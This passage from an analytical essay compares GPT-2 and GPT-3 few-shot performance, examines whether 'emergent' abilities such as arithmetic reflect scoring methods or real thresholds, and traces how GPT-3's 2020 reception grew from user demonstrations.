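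The training text probably explains much of this pattern. GPT-3's text contained much more French than GPT-2's, so even a small model could learn far more of the language from it. Natural Questions mostly tests detailed facts from Wikipedia. GPT-3's training text included Wikipedia and GPT-2's did not, yet the 1.3-billion-parameter model still answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. It seems to have been too small to store the facts, a limit that a larger model can overcome.

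The text accounts for only part of the gain at equal size. Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate answers in play while the model writes, whereas Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 take the most probable token at each step when translating. The GPT-3 translation prompts held 64 pairs, and GPT-2 had half the context length for its examples. The scores also depend on the program used to compute BLEU. Brown and colleagues used two standard programs, which gave the 1.3-billion model's translations into French scores of 21.5 and 26.1. Radford and colleagues do not say which program they used.

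GPT-2's higher LAMBADA score, 63.2%, depends on a stop-word filter, which complicates comparison with GPT-3. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 63.6% zero-shot, which is no better than GPT-2 if Brown and colleagues used a similar filter but 11 points better if they did not. The perplexities suggest that they did not. GPT-2's perplexity on the test was 8.63. The GPT-3 models closest to that had perplexities of 9.09 and 6.53 and accuracies of 54.3% and 60.4%, so a GPT-3 model with GPT-2's perplexity would have scored about 55%, much closer to GPT-2's accuracy without the filter than with it. This assumes that both teams computed perplexity the same way. If the inference holds, the usual comparison, which starts from 63.2%, understates GPT-3's zero-shot improvement over GPT-2.

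### What examples added at 1.3 billion parameters

A model of GPT-2's size could clearly use examples on some tasks. With one example, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 26.3 BLEU on French-to-English translation, more than the 175-billion model scored with none (21.2). The table shows how much several examples added at each size. WebQuestions and TriviaQA test factual knowledge. In HellaSwag, the model picks the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, and in the "cycled letters" puzzles it restores a word whose letters have been shifted in a cycle.

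| Task | 1.3 billion: none → several | Gain | 175 billion: none → several | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English, BLEU | 3.1 → 31.1 | 28.0 | 21.2 → 39.2 | 18.0 |
| TriviaQA | 19.7% → 32.1% | 12.4 | 64.3% → 71.2% | 6.9 |
| WebQuestions | 4.6% → 19.6% | 15.0 | 14.4% → 41.5% | 27.1 |
| SuperGLUE average | 49.6 → 60.0 | 10.4 | 58.2 → 73.2 | 15.0 |
| Cycled letters | 0.0% → 14.5% | 14.5 | 3.7% → 37.9% | 34.2 |
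| Two-digit addition | 0.9% → 4.5% | 3.6 | 76.9% → 100% | 23.1 |
| HellaSwag | 54.7% → 54.9% | 0.2 | 78.9% → 79.3% | 0.4 |

Brown and colleagues observed that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grows with model size. It does on four of these tasks, but on translation and TriviaQA the small model gained more than the large one, and on HellaSwag neither gained noticeably. These results fit better with examples becoming useful at different sizes for different tasks than with a single threshold between GPT-2 and GPT-3 below which examples are useless. Addition comes closest to showing such a threshold, since the small model got only 4.5% of two-digit sums right even after seeing 50 solved ones.

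Part of the gain at both sizes came from showing the model what an answer should look like, rather than from teaching it the task. The clearest sign is Word in Context, a yes-or-no task that is one of the eight in SuperGLUE. Without examples, every GPT-3 model scored exactly 0%, where guessing would give about 50%, so the models must never have produced an answer the scoring accepted. With one example, all eight models scored about 50%. They had learned only the form of the answer, but this still added several points to the SuperGLUE average.

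Examples could also lower accuracy. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank examples lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.6% to 57.0% but raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's from 67.1% to 78.1%. Examples in this format therefore clearly helped a model less than twice GPT-2's size. It is unclear whether they would have helped GPT-2 itself, because the effect did not change steadily with size, and the 760-million-parameter model did slightly better with examples than without.

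### Giving GPT-2 better few-shot prompts

Researchers first tested GPT-2's few-shot learning systematically in 2021, when they wanted to know why GPT-3's scores changed so much when they altered the prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that the order of the examples alone could determine whether a model seemed to understand a task. With four film reviews as examples, one of the smaller GPT-3 models judged the sentiment of new reviews correctly 54.3% of the time in one order and 93.4% in another.

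They traced this to three biases. The models favoured answers that appeared often in the prompt, answers near its end, and words common in their training text. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, the model classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative.

Their correction, which they call contextual calibration, needs no extra data. They replace the test input with something empty of content, such as "N/A", and record the probability p₀ that the model gives to each answer. An unbiased model would rate the answers as equally likely. They then divide each probability for a real input by the matching p₀ and pick the largest result:

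answer = the label y with the highest p(y) / p₀(y)

With one prompt, the model rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive. Suppose it then rates a real review 58% positive, so its uncalibrated answer is "positive". Calibration divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". Positive then scores 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and negative scores 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer becomes "negative". With this prompt, a calibrated answer is "positive" only if the model rates the review more than 61.8% positive.

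GPT-2's accuracy varied as widely with the prompt as GPT-3's, and calibration raised it on most tasks. The results below are for AGNews, where the model must choose which of four topics a news story belongs to, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-2 | GPT-2, calibrated | GPT-3 175 billion | GPT-3 175 billion, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 60.0% | 43.9% | 73.9% |
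| 1 | 45.4% | 67.9% | 62.1% | 77.1% |
| 4 | 44.6% | 58.0% | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| 8 | 57.1% | 63.1% | 79.1% | 84.3% |

Without examples or calibration, GPT-2 performed as well as GPT-3, which is 117 times larger. With one example each, calibrated GPT-2 also beat uncalibrated GPT-3. But calibration helped GPT-3 too, and when both models were calibrated, GPT-3 led by 9 to 28 points.

Zhao and colleagues report that a calibrated GPT-3 of 2.7 billion parameters could beat the uncalibrated 175-billion one by up to 19.3 points. That figure comes from the zero-shot row of the same test (63.2% against 43.9%), so it is weak evidence about learning from examples. The smaller model's size is also doubtful because Zhao and colleagues reached the models through OpenAI's API, as Reynolds and McDonell did in their translation tests.

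### Choosing the order of the examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, ran the most useful comparison, because they gave the same few-shot tests to four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3. They used eleven classification tasks, mostly with four examples in the prompt. They tried all 24 possible orders of each of five random sets of examples. For the 175-billion-parameter model, cost limited them to 12 orders of two sets.

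With the examples in some orders, GPT-2 scored above 90% on film reviews, about as well as a model trained on more than 60,000 labelled reviews, but its average over all the orders was only 66.8%. A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. With one order, GPT-2 scored 88.7% and the next smaller version scored 51.6%. The rankings of orders for the two GPT-3 models were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05).

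To find good orders for the examples without labelled data, Lu and colleagues had the model write its own test inputs in the same style. Most bad orders made the model give the same answer nearly every time, so they kept the orders that spread its answers to these inputs most evenly over the possible labels. The table compares this method with the average order and with the best orders chosen in hindsight from the real scores. "Most common answer" is the score for always giving that answer.

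| Task | Most common answer | GPT-2, average order | GPT-2, order chosen by the method | GPT-2, best orders in hindsight | GPT-3 175 billion, average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story (AGNews) | 25.0 | 77.6 | 83.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Opinion or fact (Subj) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 79.9 | 71.2 |
| Positive or negative opinion (MPQA) | 50.0 | 73.9 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 50.9 | 66.8 | 81.8 | 86.1 | 93.9 |
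| Type of question (TREC) | 18.8 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 59.0 | 72.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another (RTE) | 52.7 | 55.0 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 70.8 |
| Does the writer believe a clause (CB) | 51.8 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Average of all eleven tasks | 39.2 | 61.8 | 69.4 | 74.6 | 80.6 |

On average, GPT-2 was 18.8 points behind GPT-3. Choosing the order of the examples automatically closed about 40% of that gap. Choosing it in hindsight closed about 68%, but this is an upper limit that users could not reach in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. GPT-3 had much less to gain from a better order, and the automatic method raised its average by less than one point.

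The average combines two different sets of results. On news topics, Subj and MPQA, GPT-2 with a well-chosen order of examples came within about 2 points of GPT-3's average. On RTE and CB, which require comparing two statements, its average and its score with an automatically chosen order stayed close to the score for always giving the same answer. The best orders in hindsight added only 3 points on RTE and 10 on CB, where GPT-2 still trailed GPT-3's average by 11. So GPT-2 had most of the ability on the first three tasks but was unreliable, while there is little sign that it had the ability on RTE and only a weak sign on CB.

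The order of the examples also mattered less as models grew, at least on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation of the score across orders was 10.8 points for GPT-2 and 0.6 for GPT-3, but on Subj it was still 7.3 for GPT-3. *Order Matters* (2025) compares choosing good examples with ordering them well. It finds that strong examples still often give weak results in a bad order, and that orders that work everywhere are hard to find.

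Because Lu and colleagues tested both families on one set of tasks, their scores also show how few-shot accuracy grew with size.

| Model | Average over the eleven tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 51.9 |
| GPT-2, 0.3 billion | 50.7 |
| GPT-2, 0.8 billion | 57.5 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 61.8 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 62.0 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 80.6 |

Average few-shot accuracy on these tasks rose by about 2.7 points per doubling of parameters from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, and at about the same rate from the largest GPT-2 to GPT-3.

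The match is partly luck, because GPT-3 also had better training text. The steps in between are uneven. The smallest GPT-3 model did no better than GPT-2, perhaps because it was smaller than its label suggests. There are also no results between it and the 175-billion model, so the comparison could miss a sudden jump in that range. These are all classification tasks, and arithmetic would make a stronger case for a break.

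### In-context learning measured by loss

In-context learning can also be measured without using tasks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) measures how much better a model predicts text late in a long passage than early in it. The score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. A model that made no use of the extra 450 tokens would score about zero, and a more negative score means the context helps more.

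They found that this ability appears abruptly during training, not as models get larger. In every model with more than one layer, the score dropped sharply within the first few billion tokens, then stayed about the same for the rest of training. As it dropped, the models formed what the researchers call induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. After that, the score was similar for small models and ones many times larger. By the rough estimate given earlier, GPT-2 trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, so it should have been well past this point.

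Few-shot scores clearly rise with model size, but Olsson and colleagues' score can stay the same because it measures the difference in a model's loss between two positions in a text. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.4 to 3.0 between the two positions and a large model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0. Both have the same score, though the large model predicts much better throughout.

A few-shot test counts an answer as correct only if the model ranks it first. A drop in loss of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.5. If a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and a wrong one 30%, context that raises the right answer to 15% doesn't change the score. If a large model starts at 40%, the same drop in loss raises the right answer to 60%, and the model answers correctly. The same drop in loss can therefore improve accuracy much more in one model than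 in another.

The loss measure also counts every way context helps, such as knowing the topic or that a name has already come up. Working out a task from solved examples is a small and unusual part of that. Equal scores therefore do not show that small models learn from examples as well as large ones, and Pan and colleagues' tests with abstract labels suggest that they do not. Olsson and colleagues' result does show that models of GPT-2's size already used their context, so using context did not begin at GPT-3's scale.

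### The size needed for a given score

The model size needed to reach a given few-shot score depends on more than the task. Within fifteen months of GPT-2, a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as GPT-2, had roughly matched or beaten GPT-2's published results.

| Test | GPT-2, 1.5 billion (2019) | GPT-3, 350 million (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA, F1, no added examples | 55 | 55.0 |
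| Natural Questions, with examples | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| French to English, BLEU, with examples | 11.5 | 25.5 |
| English to French, BLEU, with examples | 5 | 14.5 |
| Winograd, no examples | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LAMBADA accuracy, no examples or filter | 52.7% | 54.3% (assuming no filter) |

By Brown and colleagues' formula, training the 350-million-parameter model took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-2. The differences in decoding, scoring and number of examples described above could explain its narrow wins on Natural Questions, but they are unlikely to explain a French-to-English score more than twice GPT-2's 11.5 BLEU. GPT-2's score was far below what a model with 1.5 billion parameters could achieve, as became clear within a year and a half.

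Wei and colleagues' comparison with a smaller version of PaLM showed that GPT-3's own thresholds have moved in the same way. A score that appears only at 175 billion parameters in OpenAI's 2020 models shows how large those models had to be, given their training text and prompts. A model trained on other text might need far fewer parameters.

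## Whether the jumps come from the ability or from the scoring

The model size at which an ability seems to appear also depends on how researchers score the answers. If only perfect answers count, a model's score can stay near zero while the model improves, then rise quickly once mistakes become rare. If that happened with GPT-3, part of the sudden rise in its arithmetic scores came from the scoring method.

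### How exact match sharpens a curve

Suppose a correct answer is k tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, whatever happens with the others. Exact match gives credit only when all k tokens are right, so the expected score is:

score = p^k

The table shows this score as p rises in equal steps.

| Chance of getting each token right | One-token answers | Two-token answers | Four-token answers |
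|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 24% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

Suppose an answer is four tokens long, the model gets each token right with independent probability p, and it scores only if all four are right. Raising p from 50% to 60% adds 7 points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 25. At p = 30%, the score would be below 1%. A chart of these scores would look flat for a long stretch and then rise steeply.

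Arithmetic fits this picture because a sum has several parts that can go wrong. Adding 348 and 275 means carrying a 1 twice to get 623. Someone who forgets both carries gets 513, which has one digit right out of three and scores zero by exact match. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, and they took this as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation and not reciting memorised sums. Only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit additions turned up in a search of the training text.

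The formula is only approximate for sums. A model that cannot carry gets several digits wrong for the same reason, so its errors are not independent. GPT-3's tokens often cover two or three digits, so a short answer may be a single token. It therefore makes more sense to treat k as the number of steps in the calculation.

Multiple-choice marking has a similar effect, because a more probable right option earns nothing until it overtakes the others.

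Small tests make the flat part of the curve look flatter. On a test of 2,000 questions, the lowest score above zero is 0.05%. A model that gets each token right 10% of the time would answer one in 10,000 four-token questions correctly, so it would probably score zero on that test.

### Marking GPT-3's sums more leniently

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged the idea of emergent abilities in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They reasoned that if a model's loss per token falls smoothly with size, following a power law, the probability of each correct token rises smoothly too, but exact-match scoring can still make the result look like a leap. They also attributed false leaps to tests with too few questions and to having too few large models to fill in the curve.

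Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family, including versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Each prompt gave two solved examples and asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped at the largest model size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the token additions, deletions and changes needed to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

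Next they kept exact-match scoring and generated more test questions. Every model now scored above chance, including the smallest. This is their strongest evidence against emergence, because an emergent ability is supposed to be absent from smaller models.

Their tests are weaker evidence on whether GPT-3 improved suddenly. OpenAI's API offered only four sizes, which they list as 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, a wider gap than in the original GPT-3 paper, so the tests could miss a sudden jump between them however the answers are scored. Edit distance also gives partial credit to a model that can't add but answers a sum with a number of the right length and a sensible first digit.

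We can estimate how much exact-match scoring contributed to the rise in three-digit addition. If every answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the chance of getting one digit right is the cube root of the score. This gives under 22% per digit for the 2.7-billion-parameter model, which scored under 1%; 43% for the 13-billion model, which scored 8%; and 93% for the 175-billion model, which scored 80.2%. Estimated accuracy per digit therefore rose by at least 9 points per doubling of size between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 13 points per doubling after that. This is much steadier than the rise in the score, but it is still a large improvement, with per-digit accuracy more than doubling between the last two models.

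Like Schaeffer and colleagues' model, the estimate is flawed because it assumes the same accuracy per digit however long the answer is. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts, but in Brown and colleagues' results they fell faster. If GPT-3 got 93% of digits right on every sum, it would score about 74% on four-digit addition and 69% on five-digit addition, but it scored about 25% and under 10%. It must have been less accurate at each step of longer sums, so its low scores on them did not come only from having more digits to get right.

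### Jumps under a few scoring rules

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked beyond GPT-3, at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks with many scoring rules. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable rule. Jason Wei, who led the paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and the jumps in it appeared under only 4 of 39 rules. Two of those rules, exact match and multiple-choice marking, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

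That figure would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those two rules anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that jumps did not appear under the other rules. They also warn that with so many combinations of task, rule and model family, some would show a jump by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but the figures they multiply come to about 88,000, which is still enough for a few jumps to appear by chance.

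They then produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to read handwritten digits, a task on which accuracy rises smoothly with network size, but gave credit only when a network read a whole set of digits correctly. This scoring turned the smooth rise into a sudden jump. With sets of ten, a network that reads 80% of digits correctly would score about 11%, and one that reads 95% would score about 60%.

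These experiments show that scoring can create the appearance of a jump, but not that it created every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper claims language models cannot have emergent abilities, and they accept that some abilities might really appear abruptly. They mention a hypothesis that language consists of many separate skills and that larger networks learn more of them, so a task needing several skills becomes possible only once a model has them all. Gwern similarly suggests that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many S-shaped ones.

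### Whole answers and partial credit

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often the right measure because people need fully correct answers. If someone asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but it is no more useful, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary.

Exact match is a reasonable measure of usefulness. If an application needs correct sums, the largest GPT-3 model, at 80%, was much closer to working than the 13-billion-parameter model, at 8%, even if the underlying probabilities had changed smoothly. But the jump in accuracy doesn't show that anything sudden happened inside the model.

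A model's usefulness doesn't always depend on getting whole answers right. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study of whether people's judgements of model output have thresholds, but the GPT-3 paper includes a small test. Brown and colleagues asked about 80 people per model to tell short news articles written by that model from human ones. Their accuracy was 76% for the smallest GPT-3 model, between 60% and 68% for the next five, 55% at 13 billion parameters and 52% at 175 billion. Guessing would give 50%. By this measure, the 13-billion-parameter model was nearly as convincing as the largest.

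Wei's more important point was that a smooth measure would be valuable if researchers could use it to forecast a larger model's exact-match score, and he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. In the paper that defined emergent abilities, he and his colleagues had found that loss on a task's answers was improving in small models whose scores were still close to random, but this did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

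He also gave cases in which smoother measures still changed abruptly. When models had to rewrite text in phonetic symbols, their loss on the answers had a large kink that broke the earlier trend. On another task, scores under several rules that gave partial credit all rose sharply at the same model size.

### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether the jumps remain when the scoring is smoother. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them twelve tests. Models with the same loss got the same scores, whatever their size and however much text they had trained on.

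On eight tests, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese. Scores on these stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. RACE, one of the steadily improving tests, has much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, so Du and colleagues think the difficulty of the tasks explains the different patterns.

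Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the right option also stayed at the level of guessing until loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities and is better when lower, did improve before the threshold. They explain that this improvement can be misleading. A model that always puts 100% on option A of four has a Brier score of 1.5, while one that puts 25% on every option has 0.75. Both are only guessing, but the second scores much better. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model is doing better than guessing.

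Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the answers of LaMDA, a family of Google models, with the Brier score, and the jumps in performance disappeared. Du and colleagues think the charts of this result show the Brier score divided by the number of answer options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat uninformed guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models was not progress on the tasks. That would weaken Schaeffer and colleagues' result.

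Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually once loss fell below the 2.2 threshold. They tried continuous measures only on the exams, not on the word problems, which are the closest of their tests to GPT-3's arithmetic. Their results therefore support the claim that an ability can be absent until models reach some threshold, even with fair scoring, but give little support to the idea that it then arrives all at once.

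They also suggest why abilities in GPT-3 seemed to appear at a certain model size. The GPT-3 models all trained on the same number of tokens, and larger models reached a lower loss, so size determined which of them crossed a given loss threshold. A smaller model could cross it with more training. The figure of 2.2 does not carry over to GPT-3, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens.

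### A straight line through three-digit addition

The GPT-3 paper's clearest jump is in three-digit addition, where accuracy rises from under 10% at 13 billion parameters to 80.2% at 175 billion. Each model answered 2,000 questions, so chance could move these scores by a couple of points at most. The harder problem is the gap of almost four doublings in size between the two models.

To see what could lie in that gap, it helps to convert the scores to log-odds, because a percentage has to flatten out near 0% and 100%:

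log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

In log-odds, a score of 10% is −2.20, 50% is 0 and 80.2% is 1.40. The rise from 10% to 80.2% is therefore 3.60, or 0.96 per doubling in model size over 3.75 doublings. This is a minimum because the smaller model scored below 10%. Its actual score of about 8% gives a rise of 1.02 per doubling. Each one-unit rise in log-odds multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7.

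A straight line in log-odds gives one possible history of the gap, and a late jump gives another.

| Parameters | Reported score | If log-odds rose steadily | If the ability arrived late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | Under 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 26 billion | No model | 22% | 10% |
| 52 billion | No model | 43% | 10% |
| 104 billion | No model | 66% | 10% |
| 175 billion | 80.2% | 80% | 80% |

Both columns match everything OpenAI measured at these two sizes. An ordinary S-shaped curve passes through both points, so the data do not require a sudden jump, but they cannot rule one out because nobody trained a GPT-3 model of 26, 52 or 104 billion parameters.

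The steady line through 8% and 80.2% also fits the smaller models. It passes through about 0.8% at 2.7 billion parameters and 0.3% at 1.3 billion, and Ganguli and colleagues report that both models scored under 1%. This check is weak, because many other curves would also pass through such low values.

Arithmetic improved much faster with model size than other abilities did, whether or not it appeared suddenly at a particular size. On TriviaQA, few-shot scores rose from 57.5% at 13 billion parameters to 71.2% at 175 billion, or 0.16 units of log-odds per doubling of parameters. The log-odds for addition rose about six times as fast.

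### Models between 13 and 175 billion parameters

Other groups later trained models of the missing sizes. The closest comparison comes from *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which introduced an open model with 20 billion parameters and tested it on the GPT-3 paper's arithmetic problems. Because of the cost, its developers tested the two OpenAI models, Curie (an estimated 6.7 billion parameters) and Davinci (the largest), only without examples in the prompt.

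| Model | Parameters | Three-digit addition, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8.8% |
| Curie | About 6.7 billion | 0.3% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 9.9% |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 34.2% |

A straight line in log-odds from Curie to Davinci predicts a score of about 2% at 20 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX-20B scored five times that. But GPT-J scored almost as high as GPT-NeoX-20B with less than a third of the parameters. Taken by themselves, the two open models support a long flat stretch followed by a later rise, but compared with OpenAI's models, they suggest that the rise began well before 13 billion parameters.

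Neither reading is reliable, because GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B differ in their software, tokens and amount of training text. Their training data also differed from GPT-3's. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B suspect that the two models' data contained more equations, and they cite research in which GPT-J did better on sums whose numbers appeared more often in its training data. GPT-J is slightly smaller than Curie but scored almost 30 times as high, so the training data and tokens probably mattered more than size.

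On three-digit subtraction, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 34.4% and Davinci 48.3%. The difference is about 0.2 in log-odds per doubling of parameters, close to the gentle slope on TriviaQA. If subtraction needed something that appears only near 175 billion parameters, a model with 20 billion should not have scored so close to Davinci.

The other evidence comes from models that were already better at arithmetic. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) compared several model families and found that larger models did better up to about 30 billion parameters, with little gain beyond that. Galactica, which was trained on scientific text, did no better at 120 billion parameters than at 30 billion. *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023) tested Meta's Llama 2 and found similar calculating ability at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

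These model families show no sudden jump in basic arithmetic between 13 and 175 billion parameters, but they can't show whether GPT-3 had one. By the time researchers tested models between those sizes, better training had moved most of the improvement to models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The results do make it unlikely that basic arithmetic requires a model anywhere near GPT-3's size.

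A gap then appeared on harder problems. On one test of mathematical word problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 48.3%, while the 7- and 13-billion versions both scored about 30%. All three did about equally well on problems with one or two steps, and only the largest did clearly better on longer ones. Exact-match scoring would produce this pattern if small gains in accuracy per step compounded over many steps. A real threshold for longer reasoning would produce it too, and three model sizes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

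### Forecasting a score before training the model

In practice, a jump counts as sudden if nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. Since 2023, researchers have tried to answer Wei's question about turning smooth measures into forecasts.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes several forecasting methods. One, called PassUntil, counts how many attempts a model needs to answer a question correctly. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries then gets a nonzero score, and researchers can use small models' scores to predict those of larger ones. Another method fine-tunes small models on a task so that the ability appears earlier, then uses the shift to estimate where it would appear without fine-tuning. A third predicts the loss on one collection of text from the loss on another, at up to about 20 times the compute. GPT-3's largest model used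 about 13 times the compute of its 13-billion-parameter model.

Loss predicts average scores well. According to the same source, one comparison of 31 language models on twelve benchmarks found a correlation of about −0.95 between loss and score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) also reports that models with the same loss tend to get the same scores, but calls the relationship "far from absolute". At best, a task's score plotted against a suitable transformation of loss forms a straight line, but this does not hold for every task.

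The forecasts depend on the training text staying the same. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with equal compute on different text can perform differently, which limits what an outsider can infer from another company's models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work in which loss still matched ability when researchers changed a model's design or tokens but kept the training data the same. OpenAI met that condition in 2020 by training all eight GPT-3 models on the same mix of text.

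Scores on individual tasks remain hard to forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that in one analysis as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and that choosing the scoring rule carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove it. Some scores get worse as models grow, and some fall before they rise. To handle this variety, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to extrapolate scores instead of fitting one fixed type of curve, but it still describes reliable prediction of task scores as an unsolved challenge.

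For three-digit addition, a simple forecast would have worked. The 2.7-billion-parameter model scored at most 1% and the 13-billion model scored 8%. A straight line in log-odds through those two scores would have predicted at least 75% for the 175-billion model, which scored 80.2%. Ganguli and colleagues were right that nobody could tell from an ordinary chart whether to expect 20% or 80%, but on a log-odds scale the higher number would have looked more likely.

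That forecast is easy to make in hindsight, and the same method would have failed on other tasks. Extrapolating from GPT-3's chance-level scores on Word in Context would not have predicted PaLM's later success.

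## Why GPT-3 came to be received as a break

Most of the people who marvelled at GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 had seen a video or a screenshot on Twitter, and few had looked at a scaling curve. OpenAI published the scores at the end of May, but the excitement came about six weeks later, when other people began to show what they had got the model to do. The model had not changed in between, so its scores alone cannot explain the reception.

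### From the paper to the demonstrations

Soon after the paper appeared, Gwern wrote that OpenAI had released it with no blog post or media campaign, that researchers had shown remarkably little interest, and that it seemed to have "sunk almost without a trace". He was arguing that the paper deserved more attention, so he had a reason to stress the silence. There was some response, though from specialists rather than the public. Robert Dale (2020), a language-technology industry columnist, collected headlines about the model in *GPT-3: What's it good for?* In the earliest, from 1 June, ZDNet described GPT-3 as "gigantic" and as hinting at the limits of language models. The critique by nostalgebraist and the long argument beneath it began in the same days, and one commenter mentioned the hype that he and others felt on reading the paper.

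On 11 June OpenAI opened a private test of its API. In *OpenAI API* (2020), the company told developers that they could "program" it by showing it a few examples. The press treated this mainly as business news. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, reported it for Fortune as the company's first commercial product. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened with a reminder that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse, as did the headline of ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed 'too dangerous to make public'*. Both reminders were about GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in full seven months earlier, so GPT-3's reputation in June still came partly from its predecessor.

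Users changed how GPT-3 was received by publishing what they had done with it. On 6 July Kevin Lacker published an account of giving it a Turing test, a conversation meant to show whether a machine can pass for a person. On 9 July the developer and artist Arram Sabeti posted a collection of its stories, songs and press releases. In a tweet dated 13 July, which *OpenAI's GPT-3* reproduces, the web developer Sharif Shameem showed a tool that turned a plain description of a page layout into code.

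Delip Rao (2020), a machine-learning researcher, wrote in *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype* that the model went viral among technology people on Twitter over one July weekend. He credited the demonstration videos, since the paper had been out for weeks. Most of the early ones he saw came from alumni of Y Combinator, a start-up programme, though he had no data on this. Gwern was already using the API in June, so MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, published on 20 July, can't be quite right that OpenAI had begun "drip-feeding" access only the week before. More likely OpenAI admitted a wider circle of users in July. By 4 August the news site Synced (2020) pointed to a list of applications that included a recipe creator, an all-purpose spreadsheet function and a writer of comedy sketches.

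General news outlets covered GPT-3 later still. Dale lists headlines from the BBC on 24 July, the New York Times on 29 July, the Economist on 6 August and the Telegraph on 26 August. Dale thought the articles were usually more careful than the headlines.

### Sceptics, philosophers and a prize

By 20 July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tweeted that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model "sometimes makes very silly mistakes". Six of the eight headlines Dale collected appeared after that date, so Altman was reacting to social media, not newspapers.

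On 30 July a philosophy website published Askell, Chalmers and colleagues' *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a set of short responses by nine contributors. One of them, Amanda Askell, worked at OpenAI and had co-written the GPT-3 paper. Another explained in Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* that the model stood out because it seemed to do a range of tasks reasonably well, from press releases to working code, without fine-tuning.

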